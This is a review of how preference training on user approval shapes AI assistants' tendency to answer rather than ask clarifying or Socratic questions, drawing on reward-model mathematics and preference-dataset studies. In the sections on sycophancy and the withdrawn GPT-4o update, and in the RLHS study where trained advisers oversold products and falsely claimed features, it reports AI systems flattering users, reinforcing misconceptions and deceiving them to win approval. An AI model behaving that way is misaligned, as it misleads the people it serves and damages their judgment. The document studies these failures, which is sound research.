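# Training AI assistants on user approval and its effects on questioning, learning and judgment

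## What training on approval means, and which questions are at stake

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write text in reply to what a person types. Companies first train a model on a large amount of text, then train it again to make it a good assistant. In part of this later training, people compare two replies and pick the one they like better, and the company adjusts the model to write more replies like it. But people may prefer getting an answer to being asked a question, even when a question would serve them better. An assistant trained on their choices might then answer when it should ask, so its users might learn less or judge worse.

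OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a school algebra problem that asks for the dimensions of a rectangular garden 3 meters longer than it is wide, with an area of 40 square meters. If a student typed this into an assistant, the assistant could answer that the garden is 5 meters wide and 8 meters long and show the working, which would finish the homework. It could ask whether the student wants only the dimensions or help with the method, which would take one more message but might lead to a more useful reply. Or it could point out that the description has to become an equation and ask the student how to write one. The student would still have to do the work, and might learn something from it or might just close the window.

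In OpenAI's version, the developer of a tutoring app has told the assistant to give a 9th grader hints but not solutions. The student demands the full solution anyway, and the reply that OpenAI marks as correct asks the student for the equation. Without such an instruction, OpenAI generally advises the assistant to attempt what the user asked for. So the right reply to the garden problem depends on who is asking and why, which can't be determined from the text of the problem.

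### From a person's choice to a model's habit

Preference data are pairs of responses to the same prompt (the text the model replies to), with a label marking which response was preferred. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways to collect people's preferences. Paid labelers talk with a model, receive two candidate replies and choose between them. ChatGPT users sometimes see two replies side by side and pick one. Many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, so users rate one response instead of comparing two. Any such record of which response a person liked is an approval signal.

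Labelers often mark how strongly they prefer a reply, but developers usually reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The chosen reply doesn't have to be correct or even good, only preferred to the alternative. In longer conversations, Lambert notes, people normally judge only the final exchange. A labeler who compares the answer "5 by 8 meters" with the question "How would you write the area as an equation?" therefore records only which reply they preferred at that moment, and the data doesn't include whether the student can solve next week's problem.

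People cannot rate every reply that a model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model to the preference data. This is a separate model that predicts how much people will like a response and expresses the prediction as a single number. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies the book, sets out the usual recipe, which rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the chosen response has the score r_c and the rejected one r_r, the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen one is

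P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))

The predicted chance that a labeler picks one response over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. If the reward model gives the worked solution 1.2 and the guiding question 0.2, the gap is 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler picks the solution. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible (technically, it minimizes −log P). If 73 of 100 labelers pick the solution in cases like this one, the gap settles near 1, and if 90 do, it settles near 2.2.

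The next step is to train the assistant itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate each one, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference pairs. Both methods count as preference training.

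Developers usually penalize the model for drifting from what it was before this stage. In Lambert's notation, the goal is to maximize the average reward minus β times the drift, so a small β means a weak penalty. At the exact optimum of this formula, the odds of one response over another equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). If a model starts out equally likely to solve the garden problem or ask the guiding question, and the gap is still 1, it ends up solving the problem 88% of the time with β at 0.5 and more than 99.99% of the time with β at 0.1. The assistant can therefore end up almost always giving a response that 27% of labelers did not prefer. Real training does not reach the exact optimum, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions about any particular product.

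### The other things that shape an assistant

Laboratories have never trained assistants on approval alone, and they now use several other criteria. OpenAI's listed considerations include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weight given to user approval can change from one update to the next. In April 2025, the company updated its GPT-4o model, adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal alongside other changes. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become too eager to please. The company thought user feedback had likely contributed.

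In mathematics and programming, a reward can come from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026).

 

Such a check does not depend on whether anyone likes the response. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* also describes rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model checks one by one. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, build a reward without any human comparisons. A judging model marks each criterion yes, part or no (worth 1, 0.5 and 0) and separately scores the whole response out of ten, while small programs test hard constraints such as length. The reward is a weighted average of the three scores. A rubric for the garden problem could include "does not reveal the dimensions", in which case the guiding question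 could win even if students disliked it, but it could also include "states the correct dimensions", which would favor a direct answer.

Models can also produce labels. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a written constitution that describes the values the company wants Claude to have. Claude uses this document to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings can serve the same purpose as preference data from people, but they don't record any person's approval. Human approval may still influence them indirectly, since the model doing the ranking may itself have gone through preference training.

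There is no public information on how much each part of the training contributes to current products. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In its summaries of recent models, Anthropic (2026) describes the later training only in general terms, as aiming at the constitution's values, and mentions user feedback as one possible source of data. Commercial assistants are therefore only partly trained on approval, and outsiders cannot measure how large that part is.

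OpenAI's written rules also cover when the assistant should ask a question, and they require it to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. If someone wants help with a Valentine's Day card for their husband, the assistant should ask a question, because a generic card is of little use. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and note that there are other Rochesters. So when ChatGPT answers without asking, it may be following these rules, regardless of what raters like. It may also be departing from them, since OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully follow them.

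### Three kinds of question

A clarifying question is one the assistant asks because it lacks information about what the user wants, such as the tone of the Valentine's card. A Socratic question is one the assistant could answer itself but asks so that the user works out the answer, such as the request for an equation. A follow-up offer is a closing question that proposes more help, such as "Would you like a summary?"

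People often cite evidence about one kind of question as if it applied to the others. An assistant that ends every reply with an offer asks many questions, but it may never find out what the user wants or leave the user a problem to solve. A follow-up offer comes after the answer and is easy to ignore, while a Socratic question withholds the answer, so approval could easily favor offers and count against Socratic questions in the same model. Offers can also lengthen conversations, which gives a company a commercial reason to favor them, although OpenAI states that it does not intend to optimize for time on its site that doesn't benefit users.

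Real replies mix the types. OpenAI's model answer about Rochester ends with a sentence that invites the user to ask for more information, which is an offer, or to say if they meant a different Rochester, which is a request for clarification. Any study that just counts question marks will fail to distinguish the two.

### Effort and what remains after the help

The research on users relies on four terms:

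- Productive friction is effort or delay in an interaction that improves the user's later understanding or decision. Example: a doctor catches a mistake because the software asks for a diagnosis before showing its own.
- A desirable difficulty is a condition of practice that lowers performance now and raises retention or transfer (use of the skill on new problems) later. Example: a student mixes several types of algebra problem, makes more errors today and does better on next month's exam.
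- Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an outside aid instead of doing it oneself. Example: saving a phone number instead of memorizing it.
- Unaided performance is how well a person does after the assistant has gone. Example: the student solves another garden problem on paper.

Friction is the hardest of these terms to define. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses the word for breakdowns, such as a conversation that the user abandons, but also for disagreement that may help. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) defines designed friction as constraints that a designer adds to support reflection or keep the user engaged. A delay meant to help may not do so, so the definition above counts friction as productive only if the user ends up better off. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) emphasizes preserving meaningful human work rather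 than making the tool harder to use. According to *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026), the effort required of the user depends largely on who clarifies and when. Answering a short question from the assistant at the start takes less effort than repairing a misunderstanding later.

Offloading a skill to an aid becomes a problem when someone will need the skill without the aid, or needs it to notice that the aid is wrong. Few people need to remember phone numbers, so offloading them does little harm. Unaided performance is therefore the natural measure for a student, but it is less suitable for an accountant who will always have the software. A better measure for the accountant is how good their decisions are with the assistant, including when it gives bad advice.

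### The claim as a chain

The worry about approval and questions breaks down into four links:

1. Approval signals favor answers over questions.
2. Training passes this preference on to the model.
3. Users then do less of the thinking.
4. They learn less or judge worse.

Preference data can show whether people favor answers over questions. Researchers take pairs in which one response answers and the other asks a question, and count how often people preferred each. The counts are hard to interpret because the responses also differ in length and tone, and because people are right to reject a needless question. There is a theoretical reason to expect people to favor answers, since someone who rates a single reply on the spot has not seen where the conversation would have led, but theory cannot establish how people actually choose.

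Researchers can test whether training passes the preference on by counting the questions a model asks before and after preference training, or by training copies of it on different data and comparing how many questions each asks. Comparing ChatGPT with Claude would not isolate the effect of preference data, because the two differ in far more than that. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that the effect of data on behavior is largely unaudited, because companies keep their training closed.

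Researchers can test whether users think less by running a controlled trial. They randomly assign people to a direct-answer assistant, which supplies the solution when asked, or a guided tutor, which first gives hints, questions or partial steps, and record how much of the problem each person attempts. Usage logs cover many more people under ordinary conditions, but they do not show what the same people would have done with a different assistant, or how much they thought away from the keyboard. Researchers can ask about that in surveys, but the answers depend on people's impressions of their own effort.

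A study of learning needs to test people later without the assistant, and a study of judgment needs to give them decisions with a known right answer, including some the assistant gets wrong. Research on learning that predates chat assistants can help explain why effort might have benefits later, but it cannot show how large the effect is when the help comes from a chatbot.

Testing the claim requires comparing an assistant that answers with one that asks questions. An experiment that compares people who have an assistant with people who don't tests whether AI help affects learning, and a printed answer key might do the same damage. Even if people learned more from the assistant that asks questions, that wouldn't explain why commercial assistants tend to answer directly, if they do. Training on approval might be the cause, but so might a written rule to attempt the task first, or the fact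 that the user asked for a solution.

Each link can also fail even if the others hold. Raters may like good questions. A developer can give a rubric more weight than the ratings, or override the resulting habit with an instruction, as the study modes in some commercial assistants do. A student who has the assistant do routine algebra may put the saved effort into a harder problem.

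## Why immediate approval could favor answering over asking

A clarifying question takes the user some effort right away, while its benefit, a better answer, comes later. Someone who rates the question on the spot therefore has to guess how much it will improve the answer.

### When a clarifying question is worth asking

Suppose a user asks when the football season starts, and the assistant estimates a 70% chance that they mean American football and a 30% chance that they mean soccer. A right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer is worth 0, and the bother of being asked a question subtracts 0.1. Guessing American football is then worth 0.7 on average. Asking which sport the user means and then answering correctly is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

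More generally, guessing is worth p, the probability that the more likely reading is correct, and asking is worth 1 minus the inconvenience to the user. Asking is therefore better whenever the inconvenience is less than 1 − p. If the user has just been talking about the Dallas Cowboys, p might be 0.95, and the same question would leave the user slightly worse off than a guess.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for when to ask. The assistant estimates how much better it would do, on average, if it heard the user's reply before acting, and asks only if that gain is larger than the penalty for asking. In the football example, the gain is 0.3. The gain also depends on the stakes. In one of the paper's tests, a correct guess at an animal earns 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earns 10. An assistant that is 95% sure of a diagnosis should still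 ask, because guessing earns 9.5 points on average and asking earns 9.9 after the penalty. In 18 of 20 test conditions, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative.

People seem to make a similar tradeoff. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking what drinks a bar has. They could list everything, list only one type of drink, or ask what the customer was looking for. With a long menu, participants asked more often when they had no idea what the customer wanted, but with a short one they handled the same uncertainty by listing everything.

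The football assistant could also give the dates for both sports. If the extra reading reduces the reply's value to the user by 0.05, the reply is worth 0.95, which is more than asking the question is worth. An assistant that rarely asks clarifying questions may therefore be doing nothing wrong.

Asking too much is also a failure. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) score whole conversations. The assistant gets 1 for identifying what the user meant, with deductions for the length of its messages and for mistakes such as asking again once the meaning is clear. They found that models with similar accuracy could differ substantially in efficiency and in when they stopped asking. A question is also a greater burden when the user is busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person supervising several AI tasks at once, where a question about one task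 takes attention away from the others.

### What a rater sees

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, observed that leading models often picked one interpretation of an ambiguous request and answered it. GPT-4 and Gemini both did this in the paper's example, where the word "football" was ambiguous. They speculate that this happens because raters judge only the next message, which can make a complete answer that assumes too much look better than a question whose benefit would only appear later.

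The football example shows how this could happen. Suppose each rater has a sport in mind and compares the guess with the clarifying question. The 70% who meant American football pick the guess, because it answers them completely and correctly while the question gives them nothing yet. Even if everyone else picks the question, the guess wins 70% of the comparisons, although asking is worth more on average (0.9 compared with 0.7). Raters don't see that gain because it comes one exchange later.

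Experimental evidence supports the broader idea that early ratings can reward the wrong thing. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models as advisers, for instance to shoppers. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy based on the advice, and rated the service. The real value was −1 for a purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. When the customer rated the adviser before learning the outcome, training raised satisfaction while real value fell below zero. One adviser falsely claimed that products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the customer saw a simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction and real value rose together. The advisers trained on early ratings learned to oversell products, which is different from learning to avoid questions,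 and the raters in training were simulated.

Rewards other than user approval can also favor answering over asking. According to *ICPO* (2026), models trained with automatic checks of their answers tend to respond overconfidently to ambiguous requests instead of asking for clarification. If a commercial assistant asks too few questions, this may be because its training immediately rewards a finished answer, whether a person or a program judges it.

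### How a small preference can grow in training

Suppose direct answers win 53.5% of comparisons with questions, a margin suggested by measurements of real raters. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model then scores an answer 0.14 higher than a question. At the exact optimum, training divides the model's starting odds of asking a question by e^(0.14/β), where a small β means a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model.

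If the starting model asks a question in 30% of its replies, the odds of a question are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. With β at 1, that share falls only slightly, to 27%. With β at 0.1, training divides the odds by e^1.4, or about 4, and the share falls to about 9.5%. With β at 0.05, training divides the odds by more than 16, and the share falls to 2.5%. These figures are calculated, not measured in a real assistant, but they show how raters who are almost evenly split could produce a model that hardly ever asks.

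Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result for any trait that a response either has or lacks. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but the same mathematics applies to asking questions. Their result also shows a weakness in the calculation above, which gives every answer one score and every question another. Real scores vary, and strong optimization favors the replies with the highest scores, so a few unusually high-scoring replies can reverse the direction of the change.

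For example, suppose every answer scores 0.14, while one question in ten is excellent and scores 0.9 and the other nine score −0.1. Answers still win about 53.6% of comparisons. With β at 1, questions fall slightly, to 28% of replies. With β at 0.1, they rise to 99%, and nearly all of them are excellent. An average preference for answers is therefore not enough to predict the effect of training, which also depends on whether answers or questions get the top scores.

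Shapira and colleagues also analyze a way to use a reward model without further training, in which the assistant drafts several replies and the user gets the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on which reply scores highest, not on how large the gap between scores is. If the assistant drafts four replies and every answer scores even slightly higher than every question, the user sees a question only when all four drafts are questions. If each draft has a 30% chance of being a question, this happens 0.8% of the time.

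### Why Socratic questions are harder to rescue

Missing information cannot justify a Socratic question, because the assistant already knows the answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that a question cannot have positive information value if the user's reply would not change what the assistant believes, what it has permission to do or how good its later options are. An assistant that follows the rule from Dong and colleagues would ask a student to write the equation for the garden problem only if its designers had counted the student's learning as part of the goal, in addition to the finished task.

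The benefit of a Socratic question is that the student does better later without help. Suppose that solving the garden problem tonight is worth 1 to the student, and the effort of working through hints subtracts 0.3, so the direct answer is worth 1 tonight and the hints 0.7. The hints are still the better choice if they also improve the student's result on next month's exam by an amount worth more than 0.3. But a rater who reads the whole conversation still compares 1 with 0.7, because the exam isn't part of it. A rater may need only one more exchange to see that a clarifying question was useful, but can't tell from that evening's conversation, however long, what the student will be able to do alone in a month.

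Liang and colleagues' method could in principle help by showing the rater a simulated exam result, but the simulator would have to predict how much a particular student learns from a particular hint. That is much harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution. Asking the student after the real exam would not fully solve the problem, because the student doesn't know what grade they would have received with the other kind of help.

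### Impulsive and considered choices

A student may understand all this and still demand the solution at 11 p.m. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model people whose choices in the moment differ from what they want on reflection. In their example, a party guest keeps eating potato chips while hoping the host won't refill the bowl, but a host who judges by how fast the chips disappear will refill it.

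Their model describes an online feed. The user consumes one item after another, and each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The considered self gets an average value of v per item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self pulls the user into the next item with probability m, even if the considered self has had enough. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

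session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the feed more tempting has the following effect:

| Pull on the impulsive self (m) | Average session length | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| above 0.83 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that recorded only session length would think the feed kept improving until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that produces the longest sessions can differ from the content that is best for users in only two ways. It can be more tempting, or less valuable per item but able to hold the user's interest for longer, like a series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If none of the content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable,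 session length is a good guide to what benefits users.

The company in this model tries to make its users happy and fails anyway. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that developers have tuned assistants to answer eagerly with little user involvement, and that companies have no clear incentive to change this. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, better incentives might not be enough, because the company could still mistake a user's impulse for a considered wish.

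The model fits assistants only loosely, though. It is about time spent, and rewarding time spent could encourage questions, since needless clarifying questions and follow-up offers make a conversation longer. Ratings of single replies could discourage the same questions. So the model gives a reason to distrust a late-night thumbs-up for the full solution, but it does not predict that assistants will ask too little.

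### Satisfaction over a longer period

Companies can use signals other than ratings of single replies. A user who gets the dates for the wrong sport may give the whole conversation a bad rating or stop using the assistant, and both would count against guessing. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest such signals, including surveys and the number of people who choose to use a product at all.

This is a strong objection for clarifying questions, but it depends on how the company combines the ratings. If users score finished conversations, asking averages 0.9 and guessing 0.7, so asking wins. If users choose which conversation they would rather have had, the 70% who meant American football choose the guess, because it gave them the same answer without an extra question. Guessing then wins 70 to 30, even though its supporters gain only 0.1 each and the others lose 0.9. Since developers usually discard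 the strength of a preference before training, having users judge longer conversations may not be enough to fix the problem. The labels proposed by Zhang and colleagues avoid it by counting how many users end up with the right answer, and they favor the direct answer in a tie.

Training on long-term satisfaction is less likely to favor Socratic questions. A student may be grateful after the exam without knowing which session helped most. Students who have learned to solve the problems also need the assistant less often, so a company that counts return visits could mistake good teaching for a failing product. Companies could ask students directly about their learning, but surveys produce far less data than everyday use.

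### Users who only want the task done

Many people who ask for an answer are right to want one. Chalkidis and Søgaard worry about the loss of skills, but they accept that a calculator does little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic. People can also disagree about whether a skill is still worth learning. In *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025) mention a dyslexic student who asked how much people still need to learn spelling when AI can correct it.

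Suppose hints on the garden problem have a later benefit of 1 for someone studying algebra and 0 for someone planning a flower bed, and a downside of 0.3 for both. Giving hints to everyone who sends the problem then does more good than harm only if more than 30% of them are studying algebra. If fewer are, raters who prefer the direct answer are choosing what is best for users on average, and the assistant should learn from them, even though the students would be better off with hints.

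The assistant could serve both groups by asking which kind of help the person wants. But the student may reply "just the answer", and the assistant can't tell whether that is a considered choice or an impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues count the considered preference as the real one, and a choice that someone makes in advance is better evidence of it. They suggest that platforms could learn from users who choose to turn on reminders to take a break. A student who switches on a study mode at the start of term, before there is any homework to finish, has made a similar choice.

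## What raters and users reward in preference data

A response that asks a question is often also shorter, vaguer and less confident than the alternative, so counting raters' preferences doesn't show whether they objected to the question itself. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate such differences and applies it to seven widely used datasets.

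### From pairs of responses to named features

The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It then subtracts one response's list from the other's to capture how they differ in meaning. People can't interpret the individual numbers, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few components called features. It has 32 features and uses about four per pair, which pushes it toward differences that recur across many pairs, such as one response using emojis when the other doesn't.

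To name each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what sets the responses apart. Another model then reads 300 new pairs and marks which response in each fits the description better. The researchers keep a feature only if these marks correlate reliably with its values.

Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

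P(first response wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γd))

Here z is how much more of the feature the first response has than the second, d is the difference in word count, α is a constant, and β is the effect of interest. Raters often like longer responses, and an answer is usually longer than a question, so including d keeps a preference for length from being mistaken for a dislike of questions. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much more often a response wins when it has the feature than when its rival has it, with length held constant.

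### A mild preference for direct advice

HH-RLHF is a collection of conversations that Anthropic released in 2022, in which crowd workers chose between replies from early assistants. In 24% of the pairs that Movva and colleagues analyzed, the responses differed in whether they gave direct advice or asked clarifying questions. Giving direct advice raised the win rate by 7 percentage points, which means advice won about 53.5% of the time and questions 46.5%.

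This effect is small compared with others in the study. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered the win rate by 14 points. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points.

The researchers ran the method separately on each dataset, so the features about questions have slightly different descriptions:

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
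|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4 | 10% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving substance | +3 | 9% |
| LMArena | Answers at once, without clarifying questions | −3 | 25% |
| LMArena | Asks clarifying questions or adds caveats first | −4 | 11% |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5 | 27% |
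| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Asks no follow-up questions | −9 | 11% |
| Tulu 3 | Asks for clarification when information is missing | +4 | 11% |

Some of these results seem to contradict each other. In HH-RLHF, responses that give advice instead of asking are more likely to be preferred, but so are responses that ask for clarification instead of giving substance. On LMArena, both asking and not asking make a response slightly less likely to be preferred. Some of the small effects may be noise, since only 15 of the 24 features in HH-RLHF and 7 of the 22 on LMArena reliably predicted people's choices.

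The Reddit data consist of comments that people wrote, with upvotes as the approval signal. The 31-point effect there is for a feature that combines being concise, being direct and not asking anything, so it does not isolate the effect of asking questions. For the feature that concerns only follow-up questions, the effect is reversed, and commenters who asked them did 9 points better. PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics, where a follow-up question may look like a way to avoid taking a position. Tulu 3 is a training mixture whose labels come mostly from a language model, so it is weak evidence about human raters.

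Community Alignment, another of the datasets, has no feature about questions. A single model wrote all four candidate replies to each prompt and was told to express different values in them, so the replies differ mainly in content. Raters can't show whether they prefer asking or answering if the replies don't differ in that way.

Movva and colleagues also compared a dozen features of responses, such as giving an answer or suggestions without asking a clarifying question, across five datasets. A language model marked which response had more of each feature in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. The strength of people's preferences varied greatly between datasets, and Reddit and LMArena users often preferred the opposite of what raters in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment preferred.

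People in all the datasets liked direct, on-topic responses. In Community Alignment, practical suggestions that directly answered the prompt raised the win rate by 36 points. The evidence that people want a concrete answer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they dislike questions. Responses that ask a clarifying question may lose mainly because they don't also give an answer.

### Why the true effect could be smaller or larger

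The regression finds correlations, and *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) explains why it is hard to tell which features caused a preference. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, we assume that small classes mattered and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not. A standard reward model starts with no such assumption. The same problem arises when a rater rejects a clarifying question, because the rater may have objected to its tone or another feature rather than to being asked.

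Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people a model's guesses about why they had made a choice and let them correct the guesses. In experiments on moral dilemmas and movies, with about 450 participants each, the corrections improved predictions of participants' other choices. A similar experiment with clarifying questions could show whether raters object to being asked at all or only to a particular question.

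The assistants' questions in HH-RLHF were often poor. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, the feature closest to the direct-advice feature contrasted a substantive answer with "expressing confusion or asking for clarification". Early assistants sometimes asked questions because they had lost track of the conversation, and raters were right to mark those down. Today's models ask better questions, so raters might like them more.

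The method also uses only the responses, so it can't show whether a question was necessary. This limitation matters more in HH-RLHF than in most of the datasets. There, adding information about how each response related to its prompt raised prediction accuracy from 0.647 to 0.674, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The named features captured only 30% of a reward model's improvement over guessing in HH-RLHF, compared with 93% in LMArena. The descriptions of the features are also approximate, with an average correlation of 0.33 between a feature and its description across all seven datasets.

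Because the figure controls for length, it could understate how much training would favor advice over questions. The control tests whether raters would still prefer advice if both responses were equally long, but a reward model learns from raters' actual choices. If raters favor longer responses, a one-line question is at a disadvantage both for being short and for being a question. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found that people favored the more verbose response in all three datasets they studied, and this was among the strongest preferences they measured.

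Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, so their data would not include the garden problem or most homework in these subjects. They also had no access to the private ratings that companies collect from their users. Those ratings are more recent and may favor questions more or less than HH-RLHF does.

A feature in preference data can strongly affect a reward model. On LMArena, people often preferred a response that met an unsafe request over one that refused it. A reward model trained on these choices got only 8.9% of safety comparisons right, compared with 25% for guessing. After the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no loss in other areas. They did not try this with clarifying questions, where the preference is much weaker.

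### Closing questions

In HH-RLHF, ending with a generic question such as "Anything else?" raised a response's win rate by 8 points. Giving advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised it by slightly less. The raters therefore seem to have liked follow-up offers and mildly disliked clarifying questions.

Findeis and colleagues looked at closing questions in three datasets: 10,000 conversations from LMArena, about 10,000 from a collection called MultiPref, and about 8,000 from PRISM. They gave a language model a list of 40 traits, had it mark which response in each pair showed a trait more, and compared the marks with people's choices. Their measure, called strength, is

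strength = (2 × win rate − 1) × share of pairs where the trait applies

A strength of 0 means that the trait makes no difference or hardly ever applies. For ending with a follow-up question, the strength was −0.03 on LMArena, +0.02 in MultiPref and +0.04 in PRISM. These numbers are close to zero partly because in most pairs, either both responses ended with one or neither did. When only one response did, it won about 43% of the time on LMArena, 59% in MultiPref and 58% in PRISM.

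The two studies disagree about PRISM. Findeis and colleagues found a slight preference for responses that end with a question, while Movva and colleagues found that follow-up questions lowered the win rate by 5 points. One possible reason is that Findeis and colleagues did not control for length, so a long answer that ended with a question may have won because it was long. Their trait also covers any question at the end of a response, whatever its purpose.

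### Approval for agreement

An assistant could help people judge better by pointing out their mistakes, but people may prefer one that agrees with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied this in the HH-RLHF preference dataset. They used GPT-4 to label about 15,000 pairs of responses for features such as truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred, although they also rewarded truthfulness.

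The same researchers tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with a helpful explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Claude 2 is now several generations old, so these results describe preference training in 2023, not how current assistants behave.

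More recent preference data are mixed. Findeis and colleagues report that on LMArena, the response that agreed more with the user won about 66% of the pairs where the trait applied. Even agreeing with a user who was factually wrong won about 64% on LMArena, compared with only about 32% in MultiPref. MultiPref's annotators may find it easier to side with the facts because they work through a set of examples for a research project, whereas LMArena's visitors judge replies to their own prompts. But agreement with a mistaken user came up in only 5% of pairs on LMArena and 2% in MultiPref. The researchers also used a language model to label when the user was wrong, and did not check its labels for this trait against human ones.

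### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of training on user approval going wrong in a commercial product. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the other good results. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test could not catch the problem because it also measured whether users liked the model.

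OpenAI said that several changes looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One was a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favor more agreeable responses. It did not publish a comparison that removed only the ratings data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change in the model's behavior the ratings caused. The episode concerned flattery, and OpenAI did not report whether the model also asked fewer questions.

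### Users' ratings of conversations that could undermine their judgment

Anthropic has studied approval in a much larger set of real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs about reality, adopt value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. For example, a user might ask what to say to a partner after an argument, and Claude might write a message for them to send word for word. An assistant that first asked what the user wanted to say would leave more of the decision to them.

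About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, 1 in 2,100 their value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Because so many people use AI assistants, even these low rates could mean many severe cases. Severe cases were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

Users were more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. But ratings were lower than average when there were signs that the user had actually adopted Claude's value judgments or acted on its advice against their own values, perhaps because some of these users came to regret what they did. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, and they may never have found out that the beliefs were false.

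The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. Using it to pick the best of several candidate responses did not consistently reduce or increase disempowerment potential.

This study bears more directly on judgment than the data on clarifying questions does, but it has limits. Most users never rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. People may also have given a thumbs-up because Claude was warm about a painful subject, regardless of how the conversation affected their judgment. The classifiers mainly measured the potential for harm, since the researchers could not see what users did after the conversation ended.

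### Do people dislike Socratic questions?

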